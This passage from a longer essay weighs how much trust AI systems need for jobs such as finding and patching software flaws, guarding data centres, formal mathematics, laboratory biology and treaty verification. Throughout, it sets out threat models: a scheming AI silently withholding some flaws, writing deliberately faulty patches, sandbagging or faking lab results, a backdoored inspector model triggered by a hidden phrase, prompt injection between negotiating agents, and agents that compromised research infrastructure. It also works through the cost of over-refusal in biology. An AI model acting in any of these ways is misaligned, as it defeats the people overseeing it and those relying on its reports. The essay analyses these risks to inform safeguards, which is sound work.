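Anthropic ran into that problem with Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. The company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, before releasing any model of that strength to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

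Partners often fix their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can measure only Anthropic's separate search of open-source programs. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a public dashboard, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Examined by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
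| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside check, so some of those may be false alarms.

The security firm VulnCheck judged the same project much more harshly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported. On those figures, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws they knew about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 are only part of the 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, so the share fixed is about 12%. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws.

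VulnCheck's claim that fixes had almost stopped has the same weakness. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counted only 15 new fixes in the ledger between the company's September and November reviews. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity had noted in September. The number of reported flaws in the ledger more than doubled in those two months, and many maintainers had had only a few weeks to respond.

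Even so, almost nine in ten reported flaws had no known patch. Anthropic says people are now the bottleneck, both in checking the flaws its models find and in fixing them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Repairs go faster when the owner of the code searches for the flaws. In the first three weeks of a separate Anthropic service, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software.

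Microsoft is the largest example. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that the company fixed more flaws in its October 2026 update than in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft credits language models with finding so many. Attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws.

VulnCheck counted 93,450 flaws published across the industry between 1 January and 9 November 2026. Even a low rate of exploitation can therefore mean many attacks. For example, if attackers exploited 1.4% of those flaws, they would exploit about 1,300, and twice as many if the total doubled and the share stayed the same.

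Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Glasswing's findings are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. The number would also be low if maintainers patched the flaws before attackers learned of them, and the figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Why secrecy matters more than accuracy

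People who use AI to find flaws can tolerate a fair number of false reports, because these only waste maintainers' time. But they need everyone who learns of a real flaw, including the AI, to keep it secret until a patch is ready, because a leaked report can help someone carry out an attack.

They also need to control when patches are released, because attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites Google's finding that hackers now use language models to do this.

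In October 2026, this process broke down over two flaws in PHP, a programming language that more than 70% of websites use by some estimates. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in the discovery. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since a 2024 audit. They disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other software, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use it to take over a server. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported both flaws and made the danger clear, and the developers made a fix their top priority.

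They kept the details quiet for about ten weeks. Then Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack, and copies kept spreading after the firm deleted it. The PHP Foundation says another company, Chainguard, then released the patch early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. People broke the secrecy, and better alignment of the AI wouldn't have prevented the leaks.

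A flaw can also be kept secret for only so long. OpenAI and two security firms, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same PHP flaws in their own audits. If several defenders can find a flaw independently, an attacker may soon find it too, so waiting for a perfect patch can be as risky as releasing a poor one.

Operators can make it much harder for an AI to leak the flaws it finds by running it on a closed machine with a copy of the code and no internet connection, and having people carry the reports out. This makes finding flaws one of the jobs with a lower minimal alignment target, provided the people who receive the reports are trustworthy.

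Accuracy matters more when maintainers have to decide which reports to read. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined, but that figure includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers won't fix. By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%.

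Since late October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because they receive so many. A serious flaw that an AI rated as minor could therefore become public before anyone had fixed it. Claude has instead tended to overstate severity, which makes it harder for maintainers to pick out the urgent reports.

### The flaws an AI doesn't report

An AI seeking a way into other people's computers could accurately report 999 of every 1,000 flaws it found and withhold the other one. It might not even need to remember the withheld flaw, because a later copy of the same model could find it again.

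Nothing in Glasswing's figures suggests that Claude did this, but they would look almost the same if it had. One finding in a thousand would be about 38 of the 37,966 flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding in its ledger, a short code calculated from the full description. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how anyone can recalculate it once the details are public to confirm that the description hasn't changed. This protects the record against later tampering but can't expose a flaw that was never recorded.

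Operators can test whether an AI withholds flaws it finds by planting some, as DARPA did, and counting how many it reports. If an AI withheld one flaw in 1,000 at random, they would need to plant about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including one it would withhold. They would then have to work out whether the AI had withheld an unreported flaw or failed to find it. Nine of DARPA's 63 planted flaws were missed by all seven systems, and nobody had reason to suspect those systems of withholding. A scheming AI might also recognise planted flaws and report them, or withhold only the few flaws that would give it access to something valuable.

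Having an unrelated model or a human team search the same code is probably a better test. If one model repeatedly misses a kind of flaw that it finds easily elsewhere, its operators have something specific to investigate. But this test needs a second searcher of similar skill, and models trained on similar data may miss the same flaws without any plan to do so.

### Patches and proofs

Running an exploit can prove that a flaw exists, but if the exploit fails after a patch, that is much weaker evidence that the flaw is gone, because the patch may block that one attack and leave another route open.

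In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions and whether the models had a single attempt, got feedback from tests, or could explore freely. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

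Mierczuk and colleagues chose hard cases, and developers have since released stronger models, so the results probably understate how well AI now handles routine patches. The results still matter for trust because the models tested apparently produced convincing but faulty patches by accident. A scheming AI could produce such a patch on purpose, and reviewers would have trouble distinguishing it from an accidental one.

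People would not need to trust the AI as much if it had to supply a machine-checked proof with its patch. About two-thirds of the 91 flaws that Anthropic's dashboard lists under CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers, are memory errors. In a memory error, the program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using, or uses memory it has already freed. The rule against these errors is simple to state, and a proof checker can confirm that a patched program obeys it, whoever wrote the patch.

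Many of the other flaws involve permissions. For example, one program let anyone bypass its login and become an administrator. A proof that such a flaw is gone is reliable only if the specification correctly states who may do what.

Proof has also taken a great deal of work. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of a small operating system did what its specification required. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. The proof also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. AI agents can now write very long proofs, which should sharply reduce the work, but much of the world's software is old, enormous and full of quirks that other programs rely on. PHP's developers hesitated over a single fix for that reason, so a complete, provably safe replacement would be much harder to introduce.

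### Installing patches in a hurry

A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched. Some run versions so old that PHP's developers no longer fix them.

Rushed patching can also cause failures. On 17 November 2026, a network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had stopped some systems from coming back up. The agency said only that the failure happened during scheduled routine maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a series of other failures that month, including at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that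 a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its outage.

If Clayton is right, the agency's outage was an indirect result of AI's success at finding flaws. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials that pressure to patch quickly can make such failures more likely. If each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installs 200 patches at once has about an 18% chance of at least one serious failure.

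Trying the patches on a few machines first would reduce the danger, but attackers could exploit the remaining machines during the testing. An AI could help by running those trials and working out which patches can wait. Giving it permission to install software everywhere is much riskier, because it could use that permission to install software of its own.

### Acting on a live network

In live defence, people often have no time to check the AI's decision. At a bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. A mistake causes a short delay if the AI only alerts an employee to a suspicious payment, but it could cut thousands of people off from their money if the AI can freeze accounts by itself. A treacherous AI with that power could freeze accounts deliberately, when it suited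 its aims.

An AI with good motives can still be dangerous in this job if outsiders can take control of it. A defensive AI with broad access to a company's network would be an attractive target. It has to read emails, files and web traffic that may come from attackers, and it must not follow instructions hidden in them. Operators therefore need to be able to trust the AI's behaviour under attack as well as its motives. They can still limit the damage, for example by letting the AI disconnect a single laptop immediately but requiring two people to approve the shutdown of a whole hospital's network.

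### Who gets the strongest models

Skill at finding flaws is useful to attackers too, so developers restrict access to their most capable models. In May 2026, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public without a risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June, subject to security requirements. In October the company merged its security programmes into three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*). OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to restricted security models and led to the discovery of the PHP flaws (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026).

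These restrictions give defenders only a short head start. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to build equally capable models soon. Restrictions can also leave out small organisations that need help but can't meet the conditions. They address the motives of the people using the model, so they offer no protection if the model itself is scheming.

### Guarding the computers that hold AI models

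Restricting access to a model works only while nobody steals it. A thief with a complete copy could run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Theft could also suddenly end a careful developer's lead over its competitors. The computers that hold the model often also run the monitors that watch for misbehaviour and store the logs that investigators would need afterwards, so whoever controls those computers may be able to defeat several safeguards at once.

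For these reasons, guarding AI data centres is safety-critical in its own right. Giving that job to AI creates a conflict of interest that doesn't arise when AI secures a web browser, because the AI may be guarding copies of itself or the systems that control whether it can keep running. Carlsmith's warning about AI that does a laboratory's security work applies fully here. OpenAI's discovery in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure shows that the threat can come from inside.

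Developers can still get a lot of help from an AI that doesn't control the live system. It can look for flaws in a copy of the data centre's software while people, or a different and weaker model, run the live version. Physical limits further reduce how much developers need to trust the AI. Suppose a model's files take up two terabytes, and the only line out of the building carries 10 kilobytes a second, enough for a few pages of text. Copying the model out over that line would take more than six years. Engineers would have to build the limit into equipment that no software can change, and it would not stop an employee from carrying a disk out.

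## Results in mathematics, science and medicine

Scientific work usually gives an AI much less control over important computers than guarding a data centre does. Researchers can also check the AI's results with methods that long predate AI, such as proofs, experiments and clinical trials. These checks are fast and reliable in mathematics, but much slower and less certain in biology and medicine.

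### The compressed century

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He had in mind millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expected the results to include an end to most cancer and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

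Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. One example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise what they could do with it. Amodei concludes that biology is mainly short of talented researchers, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

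This is an informed guess by a former biologist, and hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. Many other bacterial oddities led nowhere, and an AI in 1990 would have had to test a lot of them to find the useful one.

Waiting also limits how much faster thinking can help. Suppose a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, and AI makes everything else k times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

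1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If waiting takes up 20% of the time, even instant thinking makes the project only five times as fast. A tenfold gain is possible only if waiting takes up less than 10%. Because of these delays, Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, though he expects AI to get round them partly by running many projects at once. Kapoor and colleagues, writing two years later, expect human and organisational change to determine the pace.

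In his essay, Amodei assumes the AI is aligned, leaves unaligned systems to discussions of risk, and doesn't work out how aligned the AI must be. But he gives it a very large job, as a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, tells people which experiments to run and controls laboratory robots. A program like AlphaFold requires far less trust, because it only predicts the shapes of proteins, and scientists can test its predictions.

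### Seven hundred papers in a day

AI can work at nearly full speed in mathematics because the research needs no experiments on cells or patients. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about 9% led to a published result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

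OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 papers came with code in Lean, a proof-checking language, but none of these three did.

Three errors in about 400 papers without Lean code would be an excellent record, but these are only the errors that somebody has found. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each paper, checking them all would take more than 15 years of work. The model can therefore produce mathematics far faster than people can review it, unless a computer does most of the checking.

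Lean code doesn't by itself show that a paper's main theorem is correct, because Lean checks only the statement written in the code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to read such claims in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The code for a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumed that it did would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

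Even reading a theorem's statement can be a large job. The company Axiom Math used AI to write a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the final statement means, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He writes that the best evidence for the definitions being right is that the AI proved the theorem from them. The proof is good evidence against honest mistakes, which would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but weaker evidence against deliberate cheating by an AI that wrote both the definitions and the proof.

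Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Some people conclude that Lean code from an AI proves very little, because AI systems often try to game tests. Buzzard thinks people can learn a lot from the code if they first make certain checks. Checking a proof can also give the AI's code some access to the checker's computer, where it could in theory delete files, so Buzzard compiles AI-written code in a sandbox to limit that access.

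### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

A month before OpenAI's release, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages that took other mathematicians months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

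Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of one another's work. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so any agent could see which statements were ready to work on. In November, Anthropic repeated the project with a newer model and more general tools.

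| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Human direction | One researcher | None during the run |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the model wrote | About 6 billion tokens (pieces of words) | A third as much |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | A seventh as long |

The November team had an easier start, because Anthropic gave it 60 statements to aim for and 47 results from the first proof. Lean checked the mathematics, and Anthropic protected its computers by confining the agents much more tightly than the mathematics required. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no internet access. One system checked every command before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Martin writes that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

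Buzzard compiled the September proof himself on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him, and ran a separate program to check it. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof passed. The main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but other mathematicians had already formalised the smaller cases. Buzzard could accept the result without reading 13 million lines or knowing anything about Claude's motives.

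The two Fermat projects and much of OpenAI's release are therefore useful work from systems that nobody fully trusts. They are weaker evidence of how those systems would behave in jobs where sabotage would be easier and more rewarding. The Fermat proof added almost nothing to mathematical knowledge, since Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true. He values it because the same method could soon check new research as people write it and expose gaps in older work that experts have taken for granted.

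### In the laboratory

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. An experiment can fail because the idea was wrong or because someone contaminated the cells, and it can succeed by luck.

As AI proposes more ideas, more bad ones pass tests by luck. Suppose an AI suggests 1,000 possible drugs, of which 10 work. A laboratory test passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. About 58 pass, but only 8 of them work. If the laboratory repeats the test independently on those 58, about 9 pass again, and about 6 of those work. An AI that makes suggestions ten times as fast is therefore much less useful if the laboratory can't also run more tests.

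Laboratory experiments with AI have mostly dealt with goals that scientists can measure quickly. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research* (2025) describes work with the company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method for copying DNA. Scientists made the changes and sent back the results, and after several rounds the method was 79 times as efficient. GPT-5 could only write suggestions, and the scientists worked with harmless material. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI connected the model to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making a protein fell by 40%.

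The second arrangement is closer to Amodei's virtual biologist, and it requires more trust in the AI. When people run an experiment, they see the cells and keep the records. An AI that controls the robots and also writes up the results could report an experiment that didn't happen as described. Laboratories can reduce this risk by having their instruments store raw measurements where the AI can't change them, and by having people repeat a random sample of the work by hand.

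A scheming AI could hide deliberate underperformance more easily in biology than in mathematics. Most promising drugs fail anyway, so nobody would be surprised if its suggestions for a particular disease failed too.

Errors slip through more easily in written reports, since a reviewer may see only the text, and even the best AI reviewers miss many errors. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's committee on publishing, calls AI a fantastic research assistant in honest and competent hands. But in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, she judges most of what is happening to be "a total mess where science itself is under attack".

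### From molecule to medicine

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has got further in clinical testing than most drugs designed with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a 71-patient trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These groups had only 18 and 17 patients, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger trial.

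On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The company calls it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Reaching this stage means the drug has passed earlier tests, but it doesn't prove that the drug works.

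The AI behind the drug rentosertib needed very little alignment. It proposed a protein to target and a molecule, and chemists and doctors did the later work, including tests in animals and patients. A useless molecule is unlikely to look effective in a trial that randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo, even if the AI that designed it was misaligned.

That protection weakens if the same AI also chooses the patients, analyses the data and writes the application for approval. Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330. An ordinary trial might not catch a molecule designed to cause a rare or delayed harm, though designing one would be very difficult.

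Amodei argues that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. A drug with a large effect gets through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been enough. He also hopes that better animal tests and simulations will reduce the number of trials a drug needs. A large effect is easy to confirm, so a faster trial still checks the AI's work. Replacing trials with simulations would remove that check.

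### Knowledge that can cure or kill

The main objection to giving AI this job in biology is that an accurate answer may still be dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) had a program that normally avoided toxic molecules look for them instead. The program worked exactly as they intended, and in less than six hours it listed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. They made none of them.

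An AI biologist therefore has to know when to refuse and when to keep a result private. People can't tell whether it does by checking that its answers are correct. The same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack, and an attacker can split a dangerous question into several that look harmless.

Refusing too often also does harm. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the people who ask an AI about biology is malicious, and that a filter stops 99% of them but also wrongly stops 2% of everyone else. Among a million people, it would stop 99 of the 100 attackers and about 20,000 honest users, or roughly 200 for each attacker stopped.

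In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that the misuse of AI in biology worried him more than any other kind, and that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He still wants AI to do biology, but with safeguards.

Developers can also move part of the decision away from the AI. If they check who a researcher is and which laboratory she works for, the AI no longer has to guess her intentions from a few lines of text. They can give most users a version that refuses the riskiest requests, or build narrow tools for tasks such as predicting how a drug will break down in the body. These measures lower the minimal target for ordinary medical research. They lower it much less for an AI that works directly on dangerous viruses, because that AI must reliably keep secrets even from people who have permission to use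 it.

### Solving without understanding

Mathematicians, who have the best checks of any field, raise a different objection. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding it.

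A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that if AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, many of the ideas will never reach anyone. Students may also lose the problems that would have trained them. The declaration adds that companies often rush to announce results without properly crediting the work they build on.

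The medallists use "misalignment" to mean a conflict between the aims of companies and those of mathematicians. A perfectly obedient AI could cause the harm they describe just by solving every problem people gave it.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but it also drew criticism. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and found a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials. But he thinks some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He belongs to the second group and doesn't want to tell them that their attitude is wrong.

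Two further replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, so building on machine-checked proofs would continue an existing practice. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at what universities reward.

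The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving mathematicians academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as they have received it for proving an open problem. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases, and money for workshops on results that AI produces. Mathematicians who advise the company called its October release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

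Even formal proofs can add to the problem if people produce them carelessly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help but warn that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. They favour a large, coordinated effort instead.

How much understanding people need depends on what they will do with the result. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it works, and patients benefited anyway. But to use a theorem about how to train a safe AI, somebody would have to understand its assumptions well enough to tell whether they hold for the system a company is about to build.

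## Trials, simulations and cases of AI help for governments

A government deciding whether to trust a rival can't run a trial first, as a drug company does when it tests a medicine on volunteers, and it may never learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The published lists often group several kinds of help for governments under a heading such as "coordination", but the jobs need very different amounts of trust.

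| Job | How people can check the work | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an agreement | Each side reads the proposal and can reject it | That the AI didn't favour one side or leave out a better deal |
| Verifying an agreement | Other kinds of inspection | The AI's report on evidence that one side can't see, and its silence about the rest |
| Forecasting | Score old forecasts against events | That the AI is as careful on rare, important questions as on ordinary ones |
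| Advising on war and peace | Very little before the decision | The AI's judgement and motives |

### Finding agreements

Negotiators can miss a deal that everyone would accept because they are short of time or afraid to reveal how much they would concede. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could explore a huge range of possible agreements and work out what different coalitions would think of each.

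Google DeepMind tested part of this job with a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small British groups wrote down their opinions on divisive questions such as immigration. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the draft that did best in a simulated vote. The members then criticised that draft, and the system revised it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, and the statements did not decide any actual policy.

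*Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) applied similar methods to a real conflict. More than 138 people took part, and at least 84% of participants on each side supported the resulting joint statements. But people who already work for peace are much easier to bring together than two governments at war.

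Bargaining is harder than drafting a shared statement because one side's gain is often the other's loss. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues had contestants write instructions for AI agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm agents did better on every main measure, though domineering agents were good at claiming a larger share. Some contestants used prompt injection, slipping instructions into the conversation to take control of the other side's agent. A country that used an AI to negotiate would have to worry about such attacks even if the AI was perfectly loyal.

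In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. People with a stronger model got better deals, and those with a weaker one didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Poor countries could lose out in the same way if they rely on weaker models.

The right to reject a proposal doesn't guarantee a fair one. Suppose one country will sign an arms treaty only if it allows at least 40 inspections a year, and the other will accept up to 100. A mediator that knows both limits could propose 45 or 95, and both countries would sign either, so their agreement wouldn't reveal whether the mediator secretly favoured one of them. Governments can therefore use a mediator they only partly trust, as long as they keep their limits to themselves and have their own advisers look for better deals. They need to trust it much more if they tell it their secrets.

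### An inspector that can keep a secret

Countries often refuse inspections because an inspector who looks for violations also sees everything else. An AI might solve this problem, because its operators can erase what it has learned. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe how a model could act as a go-between for parties that don't trust each other. Applied to a treaty that bans certain kinds of AI training, an inspection would work like this:

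1. The two countries agree on a model, the exact question it will answer, the records it will read and the only answers it may give, "yes" and "no".
2. They install the model on hardware that both have examined, with no connection to the outside. Shumailov and colleagues imagine comparing X-ray images of the hardware with its blueprints and putting it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.
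3. The inspected country loads its secret records.
4. The model reads them and answers, and a separate filter blocks anything except the agreed words.
5. The operators cut the power, which wipes the memory.

Cryptography can already answer simple questions about private data, such as which of two millionaires is richer, without revealing the data. But it can't practically answer a question like "Do these records show a forbidden training run?", which takes judgement about messy documents. Shumailov and colleagues would use a model for such questions, which gives a weaker guarantee because it depends on the model behaving well rather than on mathematical proof.

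In their own early test, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35% of the time when asked whether the colours in a diagram followed a simple rule. That model is now very old, and it did better when it wrote a program to check.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version with three small models. Without extra defences, hostile questions extracted secrets from two of the models almost every time. Special training and a second model that screened the answers cut the leaks to about 1–4%. That is still high for state secrets, because at 3% per question, someone who asked 100 independent questions would have a 95% chance of learning something forbidden.

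One-word answers still leak some information, though far less. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, so the countries would have to fix the number of questions as well as the wording. The design by Duddu and He also requires everyone to trust the hardware maker, such as Intel or Nvidia, and China may not want a treaty to depend on an American chip company.

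### Why a hidden loyalty would defeat it

Both countries have to trust the same model because one of them sees only its answer. If the inspected country supplied the model, its rival would have no reason to believe an answer of "no".

Letting each country bring its own model doesn't solve the problem. If one "yes" is enough to prove a violation, either country can have its model output a false "yes". If both models must output "yes", a cheating country can have its own model output "no". The countries could agree to send human inspectors whenever the models disagree, but then a dishonest model could trigger inspections of the sites that the AI was supposed to keep secret.

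A shared model is better only if it has no hidden loyalty. Suppose one country's engineers secretly trained it to answer "no" whenever a harmless-looking phrase appears in the records. The model would pass every test that didn't include the phrase, and that country could then cheat for years by adding the phrase to its files. The model might also leak the other country's secrets, for example by varying how long it takes to answer.

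Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already checked the model for known backdoors, so their design doesn't address this danger. Publishing the whole model would let both countries examine it, but a country that wanted to cheat could then test records on a private copy until it found some that fooled the model. A treaty inspector therefore needs very little access and doesn't need to understand most human values, but the countries need unusually strong evidence that it is honest.

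They can avoid some of this by using AI judgement only where nothing simpler works. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic inside a data centre with network taps. Inspectors would pick random samples from records that the operator could no longer change, and evaluate them on computers with no outside connection. Rerunning a sample can show whether it came from a permitted model, without relying on an AI's judgement. According to the working paper on this design, confidential data would never leave the building, even encrypted. If 1% of the recorded work broke the rules, 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of it.

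People can do part of the job too. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, let each other's inspectors get physically close to secret missile and warhead designs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that certain preparations, such as developing inspection methods that protect private data, would reduce the secrecy risks of inspecting AI chips to a level that proved manageable in nuclear arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in.

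### Counting the chips under Plan A

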